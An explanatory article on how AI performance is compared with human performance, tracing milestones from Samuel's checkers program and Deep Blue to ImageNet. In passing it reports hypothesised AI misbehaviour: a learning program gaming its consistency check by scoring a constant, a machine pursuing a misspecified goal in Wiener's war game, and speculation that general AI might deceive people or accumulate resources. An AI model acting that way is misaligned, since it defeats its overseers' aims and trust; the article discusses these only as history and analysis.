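# AI systems that surpass human performance: the benchmark milestones and their effect on safety concern

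## How machine and human performance are compared

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now outperform people at many tasks that once seemed to need human intelligence. Programs surpassed the best human players at checkers, chess and Go between the 1990s and the 2010s. Later systems outperformed various groups of people at labelling photographs, school and professional examinations, and some kinds of mathematics.

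Researchers, company leaders and governments have used these results in arguments about safety. Some argue that people will struggle to control a machine that outperforms them, and that each new result brings this problem closer. Others reply that a high score on a narrow test is poor evidence of what a system can do elsewhere, let alone of whether it is dangerous. Both sides rely on comparisons between machines and people, and the quality of those comparisons varies considerably.

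A *milestone* is a result that the public sees as marking a new level of machine ability. The best known is probably the 1997 match in which IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Whether a milestone deserves its reputation depends on what the machine did, which people it faced, and what the task measures.

### Benchmarks

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school math word problems, and a system earns credit when its answer exactly matches the correct one. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the progress in AI, because every system answers the same questions and anyone can easily rerun the test.

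*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon of interest. For GSM8K, a set of math word problems, that phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. For example, a contest for students without calculators has low construct validity as a test of arithmetic in general, because its writers picked numbers that are easy to work with by hand.

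Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for large language models. Of these, 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, meaning that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure. Only 32.4% compared results with human scores, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions or answers in a system's training data. A model trained on a web page containing the GSM8K answers may reproduce them without doing any mathematics. Removing contamination would not solve every problem with test scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites several studies in which trivial changes to a question, such as new names in an arithmetic problem, considerably shifted language models' scores.

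Benchmarks also become *saturated* as systems improve, meaning that the leading systems score so near the top that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. If the five best models all score between 97% and 98% on a test of 200 questions, at most two correct answers separate the first from the fifth.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measure saturation with an index. They divide the gap between the best and the fifth-best model's scores by the standard error of that gap to get a ratio R, then compute exp(−R²). A value near 1 means that the leading models are indistinguishable. When calculating the standard error, they replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large tests do not dominate the results. For example, if the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on a benchmark of 10,000 questions, the calculation uses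 100 questions. The standard error is then about 0.034, R is about 0.60, and the index is 0.70, just enough to count as "high" saturation. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied had high or very high saturation.

That count depends heavily on the square root. If the formula used the full 10,000 questions instead, R would rise to about 6 and the same benchmark would look entirely unsaturated. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice across their whole sample, the order of the benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same category. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the figure of 29.

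Saturation is also different from reaching human level. Even when all models score above people, a benchmark remains useful for comparing them if their scores still differ clearly.

### Which humans?

A *human baseline* is the score of a particular group of people under particular conditions, which researchers compare with a machine's score. For example, 40 nurses might take a 100-question test on drug doses in one hour, without reference books, and their average score would be the baseline. A machine reaches *human parity* when its score equals the human baseline within measurement error. If the nurses average 80% and a machine scores 82%, the machine is at parity, because the standard error of its score on 100 questions is about 4 percentage points.

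*Superhuman* means scoring above a stated human baseline. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division even when the baseline is the best person alive. Stating the baseline matters because writers use the word for very different levels of performance. Kearns applies it to language models that beat average human accuracy on a benchmark. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reserve it for the top of a five-level scale. Their lowest level of AI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" begins at the 90th, with two levels above "Expert".

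Machines are often compared with one of four kinds of human reference. An untrained crowd worker signs up online, is paid a small fee, and starts after reading the instructions. A trained individual has studied or practised for the task. A professional does similar work for a living. The fourth reference is the best living performer at the task. To see how much the choice of reference matters, suppose that a machine and several groups of people each have to name the species in 1,000 photographs of birds.

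| Who took the test | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained crowd workers | 40% |
| Volunteers after a month with a field guide | 68% |
| The machine | 77% |
| Professional ornithologists | 86% |
| The best birdwatcher alive | 97% |

A press release could truthfully report either that the machine nearly doubles the human score or that it makes over 50% more mistakes than a professional, because the two claims compare it with different people. Testing it on more photographs would not resolve the disagreement, since the machine's standard error is already down to 1.3 points.

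Researchers disagree about which people AI systems should be compared with. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, and would report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge English writing against people who are literate and fluent in English. On the bird test, the machine might land in the 99th percentile of a representative sample, because most adults know few birds, but fall below the median of working ornithologists.

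The best person alive is also an awkward reference point because that person can be hard to identify. Chess tournaments identify the strongest players, but nobody knows who would do best on a new set of questions, and a sample of 40 people is unlikely to include that person. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the sample maximum partly because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

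When people work in teams, whether a model outperforms them can also depend on how the teams' results are combined. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition on a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts, in eight teams, had four and a half hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. OpenAI's model o4-mini outperformed the average team but did worse than all the teams combined, where a problem counted as solved if at least one team solved it. Models have since scored far higher than o4-mini on FrontierMath.

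The rule for combining people's answers can change the human baseline. If three people each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them gets about 90% right. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) therefore recommends publishing the rule along with the individual answers, the number of people per question and the training they received. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, checks whether the human score came from average people or experts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations, calls for the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important differences between the human and machine tests.

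Test conditions should ideally differ little between people and machines. Burnell and colleagues want both to have the same instructions, answer format and access to tools. Human scores shift with test conditions, as the language tests of 2018–2022 showed.

### Matches and Elo ratings

In a chess match, the opponent sets the problems, and a stronger opponent sets harder ones. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *AI Evaluation*, calls this "peer confrontation" and distinguishes it from testing on a collection of problems, because the result of a match is relative to the participants. For example, winning 90% of games against grandmasters shows more skill than winning 90% against beginners.

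Rating systems deal with this by putting all the players on one scale. An *Elo rating*, named after the chess master and physics professor Arpad Elo, is a number for playing strength from which anyone can compute the expected score between two players:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win counts as 1, a draw as a half and a loss as 0. With equal ratings, d is 0, the power of ten equals 1, and the expected score is one half. With a 400-point lead, the exponent is −1, so the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. Over 100 games, the expected total is about 91 points, which could be 91 wins and 9 losses or 82 wins and 18 draws. An 800-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.99 per game.

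Official values differ slightly because FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, uses a lookup table based on a different bell-shaped curve. The table assigns 0.92 to leads of 392 to 411 points.

Elo ratings have two limits when used to compare machines with people. They are valid only within the pool of players whose games produced them, so a program that has played only other programs has no rating on the human scale. The formula also predicts a game's expected score from the rating difference alone, so it cannot account for an opponent who is weak in general but has found a way to beat one particular strong player.

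### Average and worst-case performance

In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) asks whether a chess computer is good at chess if it could defeat a world champion and then lose to an amateur. Something similar has happened in Go, where programs far stronger than any professional have lost to people using unusual strategies.

How machine and human performance compare depends on how results are combined across problems. Hernández-Orallo defines average-case performance as the sum, over all problems, of the system's expected result on each problem multiplied by the probability that the problem comes up. Worst-case performance is the lowest expected result on any problem, however rare.

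Suppose that 90% of the bird photographs show the bird in daylight and 10% show only a silhouette, and that the machine identifies 83% of the daylight birds and 23% of the silhouettes. Its average is 0.9 × 0.83 + 0.1 × 0.23, which is the 77% in the table. If each kind of photograph counts as one problem, its worst-case performance is 23%. If a nature reserve then used the same machine for an evening count in which half the pictures were silhouettes, its average would drop to 53%. The volunteers might also do worse in the evening, but nobody could tell how much worse from their score of 68%.

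An average score is a reasonable guide when future problems will resemble the test, but a much weaker one when an adversary, such as a game opponent or a network attacker, can choose the problems. Hernández-Orallo also warns of the opposite bias, in which researchers who pick the problems for testing their own method may measure something close to its best case.

### Three claims about a result

Suppose that a language model outscores chemistry graduates on a multiple-choice chemistry exam. Commentators might draw any of these conclusions:

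- The model got more questions right than the graduates did (a claim about the score).
- The model is better at chemistry than the graduates are (a claim about the underlying ability).
- The model is dangerous or hard to control, so its developer or a government should restrict it (a claim about control).

Before concluding from a chemistry exam that a model is better at chemistry than graduates, researchers have to rule out contamination (exam questions appearing in the training data) and show that the gap in scores exceeds measurement error. The graduates must have taken the same exam under comparable conditions, and the questions must cover what chemists do, including work that does not fit a multiple-choice format. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) adds that researchers should identify which aspects of human behavior they are comparing.

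The exam must also measure the same thing in a machine as in a person. Burden imagines giving a written intelligence test to a dog, which scores zero because it cannot read. That score reveals almost nothing about the dog's intelligence, though the test may work well for people. With a language model, an exam could instead overstate reasoning ability if the model was trained on a large share of the chemistry literature and can recall answers that a student would have to work out.

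Burden separates evaluations of performance, which measure how a system did on a test, from evaluations of capability, which are attempts to infer the properties that produced the result. An estimate of capability should stay the same when the mix of easy and hard questions changes. The bird machine's score of 77% doesn't meet this requirement because it depends on the mix of images, but a statement that the machine handles most daylight photographs and few silhouettes would.

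Arguing from an ability shown on a test to a need for control requires premises about the world outside the test. One is that the ability can do serious harm, which is easier to argue for chemistry than for Go. Arguments that a system could outmaneuver people in general also require the system to be generally capable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) excludes the Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold from its definition of superintelligence because each is superhuman in only one domain.

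The argument also needs an explanation of why the harm would happen. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks, and their ability tests don't measure those tendencies. Alternatively, a malicious user could intend the harm. Either way, the system or its user needs the means to act, such as software tools, money or a laboratory.

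Another question is whether people would notice a problem and be able to correct it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from the difficulty that people are poor judges of answers better than their own. Finally, someone who wants a particular restriction must show that it would reduce the danger.

Morris and colleagues report that some people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, as the point where extreme risks begin. On this view, such a system might deceive people, accumulate resources or improve itself. Morris and colleagues also note that the order in which a system gains its skills may matter, for example if it became strong at chemical engineering before it became strong at ethical reasoning. The case for controlling a model does not always depend on a superhuman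 score, because a model that did worse than the chemistry graduates could still help a poisoner who had never studied chemistry.

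## Checkers, chess and the first warnings about control, 1950–1997

In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play chess by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the positions it reached. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, used the same approach for checkers, whose simpler rules let him concentrate on machine learning. He had a program running in 1952, added learning in 1955 and showed it on television in February 1956. By 1960 the program had become the main example in a dispute over whether people could keep control of machines.

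### How Samuel's program learned

A game of checkers involves about 10^40 possible choices of moves, far too many for any computer to examine. The program that Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), described therefore looked at least three moves ahead, went further when a capture was pending, and never went beyond 20. It then estimated the value of each board it had reached with a weighted sum:

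score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature, such as mobility or control of the center, and each w is that feature's weight. The program computed the piece advantage separately, by a rule it could not change. To choose a move, it worked backward from the scored boards, assuming that it would pick the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent would pick the lowest.

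The program learned by changing the weights it gave to features of the board. If it scored a board at +4 and one move later found, by looking ahead, that its position was worth +10, the first estimate was too low. The features that had raised the score needed more weight, and those that had lowered it needed less. The program kept a running correlation between each feature and these corrections, and set the weights from it. The rule exaggerated differences, so a feature with three times the correlation of another got eight times the weight. The program moved features that repeatedly had the lowest correlation to the back of a reserve list and replaced them with others.

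The program practised by *self-play*, competing against itself as two players that Samuel named Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received a copy of Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost three games, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. Samuel chose not to supply standard openings or other expert advice, decades before programs learned Go with no human examples. But he wrote all 38 features himself, because he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent them.

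Samuel also tested a version that learned by rote. It stored about 53,000 boards with their scores, so reaching a stored board during a search had the effect of looking further ahead. This version opened well and handled endgames competently but played the middle game poorly. The version that adjusted its weights played a good middle game but opened weakly, and after 28 games of practice it still could not win a standard ending with two kings against one.

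### How strong the program was

Samuel reported that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who wrote its program in 8 to 10 hours of machine time. The only human baseline for this claim was Samuel himself. The mathematician Norbert Wiener pointed out in a later book that Samuel was no checkers expert, and that with some instruction and practice he was able to beat the program again. Burck (1964) wrote in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a report for *Fortune*, that the program was still beating Samuel consistently in October 1964, though it may have improved in the meantime. Samuel claimed only that the program played a "better-than-average" game against other people.

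In 1962 Arthur Samuel's checkers program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM's publicity presented as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's best players. The computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer checked both the game and the publicity in an account reprinted in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*. He found that Nealey had not yet won the state title and had not played in any of the leading events. The game was a draw until Nealey made a basic mistake and gave up the last piece guarding his back row. The program later blundered too, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

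Nealey won the postcard rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the program played four games against each of the two contenders for the world championship, Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, and lost all eight. Schaeffer nevertheless found publications from the 1970s that called computers unbeatable at checkers. When he asked why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his own checkers project, an official began, "Didn't Samuel solve that game thirty years ago?"

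### Wiener's argument

Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, used the checkers program to argue that learning machines could be both effective and dangerous. His argument has four steps:

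1. Learning machines can outplay the people who program them.
2. Machines act faster than people can understand what they are doing.
3. Human criticism may therefore come too late to prevent harm.
4. The goal that wins the game may not be what the machine's owners want.

The evidence for machines outplaying their programmers came from checkers. Wiener wrote that learning programs became markedly better than their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play, somewhat longer than Samuel's own figure. He added that the programs were clumsy at finishing off an opponent because they used one strategy throughout, while the endgame calls for another. He expected a second round of learning, on boards with few pieces, to help.

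Wiener concluded from the programs' victories that they "escape from the completely effective control" of their maker. This is true only in the narrow sense that Samuel could not predict his checkers program's moves. Even after losing to it, he could still print out its leading weights, restore an earlier version or switch it off.

Wiener based his argument about speed on computers in general. A driver whose senses are too slow may hit a wall before braking. He also compared people in charge of fast machines to patients with locomotor ataxia, who have working muscles but cannot stand because they cannot feel where their limbs are. An off switch is likewise little use to someone who does not know when to press it. For example, the owner of an automated bottle factory might go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

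Checkers gives little support to the argument about speed. Samuel's program took about 30 seconds per move, and nothing irreversible happened while he worked out why it had chosen one. Speed matters when a machine's actions have lasting effects before anyone reviews them. Even with unlimited time, people may be unable to tell whether a machine's decision is good. Researchers now study this problem as *scalable oversight*.

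Wiener's warning about goals is the part that later writers on AI safety quote most. He expected the military to use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points but let the country be destroyed. He compared this to W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener wrote that people who use a machine they cannot interrupt should check that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire" and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

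This warning is older than Samuel's learning program. Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* reproduces a newspaper article that Wiener drafted in 1949, in which he already predicted that machines would do what people ask of them, not what they ought to ask. Results in checkers can do little to confirm the warning, because a game's rules settle who has won. Wiener made this point himself in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), writing that players may doubt how to win but never whether they have won.

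But Samuel's paper does contain two small examples of the problem. If the programmer reversed the sign of the piece-advantage term, the program would play to lose its pieces and get better at it with practice. The second, less obvious example involves how the program adjusted its weights, which was to make its score for a board match its score a few moves later. Samuel observed in a footnote that the program could pass this test by scoring something that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board. The scores would then match perfectly but give no indication of who was winning. He prevented this by forcing the program to count pieces.

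### Samuel's refutation

In September 1960, Samuel replied in *Science* to Wiener's claim that machines can go beyond their makers, reusing Wiener's title with the words "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a program seems to have are either the programmer's own or follow from those by rules the programmer wrote.

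Wiener had anticipated the objection. His article opens by rejecting the popular idea that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put into it, and *God and Golem, Inc.* returns to the point. Wiener granted that Samuel had, in one sense, built in the program's abilities, but argued that he had not foreseen all its habits, or he would have beaten it easily. This does not quite follow, since Samuel could have understood the method perfectly and still been too slow to carry it out. This was roughly Samuel's own view; according to Burck, he held that the program used no technique unknown to people and won through memory, accuracy and speed. The distinction matters little for control, because a supervisor who understands the rules but cannot work out their consequences in time is still in the position Wiener described.

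The refutation also doesn't answer Wiener's warning about goals, because the machine in his war game needs no will to do harm. It only has to follow the rules it was given. Wiener made this point more plainly in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview U.S. News & World Report conducted with him in February 1964. He said that if machines got the better of people, it would be suicide, not assassination, and that machines would declare war only if people created a setup in which they could.

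Samuel's reply is strongest against another passage, in which Wiener compared intelligent machines to the clever Greek slaves of Roman masters and argued that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. Slaves have wishes of their own, but nothing in the checkers program suggested that it had any or would acquire them by playing better.

Samuel kept to his position in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he told *Fortune* that machines might one day rewrite their own rules or design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He argued that people would need still greater understanding to do this, which would keep them in charge. He acknowledged one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people, but considered building one about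 as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

The exception mattered because most of the later milestones came from artificial neural networks, which are loosely modeled on the brain. Their builders can train them without understanding in detail how they reach their answers. Samuel's assurance depended on human understanding keeping pace with the machines' abilities, which Wiener had given reasons to doubt.

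In comments sent to a colleague in March 1981, Samuel (1981) accused Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". This was a reasonable verdict on the previous twenty years, but those years were a weak test of Wiener's argument, since few computers of the period both learned from experience and took fast, irreversible actions.

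The public took up Wiener's article at a time of wider anxiety about machines. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the article as the symbolic start of a new way of thinking about people and technology, in a decade preoccupied with automation and nuclear war. In 1964, Burck listed three common fears about computers: mass unemployment, machines so intelligent that people would feel humiliated, and, closest to Wiener's own fear, people handing over decisions they ought to make themselves.

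### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, published a different argument in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

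Good started from a definition and considered what would follow if something met it. His argument did not depend on results in checkers, chess or anything else. The eight defeats of Samuel's checkers program in 1966 had no bearing on it, nor would a stronger program have, because no game-playing program could design a computer.

The conclusion also requires each improvement to make possible another that is not much smaller, which Good did not establish. If every generation of machines is 10% better than the last, ability grows without limit. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 22%. Which pattern is closer to the truth depends on how hard it is to design better machines and how far progress has to wait for experiments or new hardware, neither of which follows from Good's definition. Wiener's warning does not require a machine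 that is better than people at everything, since a simple system that acts quickly toward the wrong goal would be enough.

### Chinook and Deep Blue

Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began work on the checkers program Chinook in 1989. Like Samuel's program, it searched ahead and scored boards with a weighted sum of features, but its programmers set the weights by hand. They also added a library of opening moves and a database of endgames. By 1994 the database held the result of best play for all of the roughly 444 billion positions with eight or fewer pieces. Chinook could therefore play perfectly in the endgame, where Wiener had found the early programs clumsy.

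Chinook's main opponent was Marion Tinsley, probably the best checkers player in history, who had lost only a handful of games since 1950. Tinsley won their first match in 1992. In 1994 they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness, and Chinook took the title. Tinsley died the next year, so nobody knows who would have won a full rematch. In 2007, Schaeffer and colleagues proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that the game is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. A program using that proof can never lose from the normal starting position.

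IBM's Deep Blue applied much the same method to chess on a far larger scale. Its builders, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, describe the 1997 version in *Deep Blue* (2002). The machine had 480 special-purpose chess chips and examined an average of 126 million positions a second during the match. Its evaluation function recognized about 8,000 features of a position, which the team weighted largely by hand. Grandmasters prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions, backed by a database of 700,000 master games. Deep Blue could also look up the result of any ending with five or fewer pieces, and of some with six.

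| Match | Program's wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuel's program v. Nealey, 1962 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Samuel's program v. Nealey, 1963 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Samuel's program v. Hellman and Oldbury, 1966 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chinook v. Tinsley, 1992 | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| Chinook v. Tinsley, 1994 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Chinook v. Don Lafferty, 1994 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| Chinook v. Lafferty, 1995 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1996 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
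| Deep Blue v. Kasparov, 1997 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, by 3½ points to 2½ in 1997. This was a much better comparison with human performance than Samuel playing his own program, but six games are too few to show which side was stronger. Deep Blue scored 58%, with a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so the two could have been equal, or Kasparov could even have been slightly stronger. Strictly, the match showed only parity with the best human player. Later programs were clearly stronger than top players. In 2005, for example, the chess computer Hydra beat Michael Adams, one of the world's top ten players, by 5½ to ½.

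### Why Deep Blue caused little fear of losing control

The 1997 match attracted enormous attention, and some coverage was anxious. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". The anxiety was mostly about human pride, though, and few people argued that Deep Blue showed a need to restrain computers. Kasparov's complaint was almost the reverse of Wiener's, because he suspected after losing the second game that people had been helping the machine. IBM denied this.

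Deep Blue lacked most of what Wiener's argument required. It calculated too fast for anyone to follow, but it could only propose chess moves, which a member of IBM's team then played on the board. Its goal was checkmate, which was what its owners wanted. Unlike Samuel's program, it did not revise its own strategy by playing, and its engineers adjusted it between games. Good's argument did not apply either, because a machine that only plays chess cannot design its successor.

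Newspapers could also easily explain that Deep Blue won by checking millions of positions a second, and most people saw no reason why a faster version would become good at anything else. They were right about Deep Blue, but the same reasoning would not apply to a system that learned many tasks by one method, or one that controlled something more important than a chess game.

### The AI effect

Many AI researchers saw the quick dismissal of the result as another example of the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Pamela McCorduck wrote in *Machines Who Think* (1979), her history of the field, that each time a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, critics replied that this was not thinking. Douglas Hofstadter credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with another well-known version, that AI is whatever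 machines have not done yet.

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that the builders of a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, after Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told *The New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought but now realized it didn't.

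But Hofstadter may have changed his mind because of the evidence, rather than moved the goalposts. The belief that strong chess requires general intelligence was testable, and Deep Blue refuted it by playing at the level of the world champion while being unable to do anything else. In benchmark terms, chess turned out to have low construct validity as a test of general intelligence.

Samuel had also discounted a win like Deep Blue's long before it happened. Burck reports that in 1964 he expected a future champion chess program to win as his checkers program did, by fast, accurate and unimaginative analysis. But the computer scientist Drew McDermott defended Deep Blue in *The New York Times* in May 1997, arguing that denying that it thought about chess was like denying that an airplane flies because it does not flap its wings.

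Checkers fits the AI effect less well. After the Nealey game, the public and many scientists credited the machine with far more than it had done. The belief that computers had mastered checkers lasted for decades, even though human champions could still beat them easily.

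## Image classification and Atari games, 2011–2015

Deep Blue's engineers wrote most of its chess knowledge by hand, but between 2011 and 2015 researchers made rapid progress with artificial neural networks, which learned from examples or by trial and error. Two announcements in February 2015 became milestones. A Microsoft team reported that its system made fewer mistakes than a person at labelling photographs. DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought a year earlier, reported that one learning method could play dozens of Atari video games about as well as a professional games tester. Each human baseline came from only one person.

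### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, sorted by what they show. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly contest that its creators ran on part of the collection from 2010. Competing programs trained on about 1.2 million labelled photographs and then labelled 100,000 new ones, choosing from 1,000 labels that included more than a hundred breeds of dog.

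Each photograph had one official label, even if it showed several things, such as a strawberry and an apple. A program had no way to determine which object had been chosen as the label, so the organizers allowed five guesses per photograph. The *top-5 error* is the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC Labs America and two universities | 28.2% |
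| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% |
| 2012 | University of Toronto | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 | Google | 6.7% |

The winning systems in 2010 and 2011 described each photograph with features that people had designed, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and learned only how to weigh them. The Toronto team of Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used a *convolutional neural network*, which learns the features too. The network slides small grids of weights across the image, and each grid produces a high number where the image matches its pattern. Later layers do the same to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to combinations of edges and eventually parts of objects. The last layer gives each of the 1,000 labels a score. After each batch of training photographs, the computer adjusts all 60 million weights slightly in the direction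 that would have reduced the error.

The runner-up in 2012 used the older approach and had an error rate of 26.2%. By 2014, almost every team had switched to convolutional networks.

### Where the human figure came from

Russakovsky and colleagues also tested people. Untrained annotators found the task extremely hard, mostly because they did not know which labels existed, so the team relied on two annotators who practised first. The two used a web page that listed all 1,000 labels with 13 example pictures each, and averaged about a minute per photograph.

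The first annotator was Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford and one of the paper's authors. He practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 from the test set with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The second annotator practised on only 100 photographs and got 12.0% of 258 wrong. Nearly half of those mistakes came from overlooking the correct label in the list.

Google's 2014 winner, GoogLeNet, made 102 mistakes on the photographs that Karpathy labelled, while he made 76. If the two had been equally good, he would have led by this much only about 2% of the time. But if the organizers had tested only the second annotator, GoogLeNet would have counted as superhuman in 2014, and the 2013 winner would already have matched human performance.

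Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different kinds of mistakes. Karpathy confused similar breeds or species 28 times, compared with 7 for GoogLeNet, and 18 times he missed the right label because he was unaware of it. GoogLeNet made 22 mistakes because objects were small or thin, such as an ant on a stem or a quill in someone's hand, while Karpathy made none for that reason. GoogLeNet also made 13 mistakes on photographs with color filters.

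About 60% of his mistakes therefore came from gaps in his knowledge of dog breeds, other species and the list of labels. Someone who knew these better might have scored higher without having better eyesight. This makes the contest a weaker comparison of human and machine vision, since much of the human score depended on how long the person had studied.

The combined results of two people were also much better than those of one. On 204 photographs that both annotators labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%. Karpathy's optimistic estimate of his own error rate, without careless slips, was about 3%.

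### Microsoft's 4.94%

In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, by Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft, reported a top-5 error of 4.94% from six combined networks. Its subtitle begins "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". The researchers modified the rectifier, a simple function that each unit of a network applies to its input. The usual version leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, but theirs multiplied negative numbers by a factor that the network learned. They also found a better way to choose the starting weights, so that signals did not fade in networks with many layers.

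The human figure was too uncertain to support the subtitle. Its standard error is

√(0.051 × 0.949 / 1,500) ≈ 0.0057

or 0.57 percentage points. Microsoft's lead was 0.16 points, less than a third of that. On 1,500 photographs, an error of 4.94% amounts to 74 mistakes, compared with Karpathy's 76. His true error rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4.0% and 6.2%. The machine's score was much more precise, with a standard error of only 0.07 points, because it came from all 100,000 test photographs.

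The result therefore showed parity with Karpathy. But this calculation accounts only for chance in which photographs he received, and not for the choice of annotator. That choice mattered far more, since the second annotator had an error rate of 12.0%.

The Microsoft team qualified the subtitle's claim in the text. They wrote that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision" in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes with everyday objects. Their system made no mistakes on 113 of the 1,000 labels but missed 49% of the letter openers. In the conference version, they wrote that they had exceeded the "reported" human level, and noted that another method had reached an error rate of 4.82% at about the same time.

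The Chinese company Baidu announced an even lower figure, 4.58%, in May 2015. The contest's organizers then found that Baidu's team had sent at least 200 sets of answers to the test server, far more than the two a week allowed, and barred the team for a year. Each submission returned a score on the secret labels, so a team that tries many slightly different versions and keeps the best can gain a little by luck. Such a gain matters when teams are competing over tenths of a percentage point.

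### Better-trained people and better labels

Allowing five guesses per photograph removes the need to make some of the hardest distinctions. ImageNet has five labels for turtles, so a program that recognizes a turtle can list all five and be sure of a correct answer. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) instead allowed one guess per photograph but accepted any label that experts judged correct. To decide which labels were correct, the team reviewed 40,000 photographs, wrote a 400-page guide to the labels and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years of experience.

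Five of the paper's authors then trained for the task and labelled 2,000 photographs, half of them from the original collection. On that half, the best person scored 97.3% and the best model of 2020 scored 95.5%, a difference that chance would produce less than 4% of the time. All five people outscored the models of early 2015 by 3 to 9 percentage points. With a stricter rule and better-trained people, Microsoft's system would not have reached human level.

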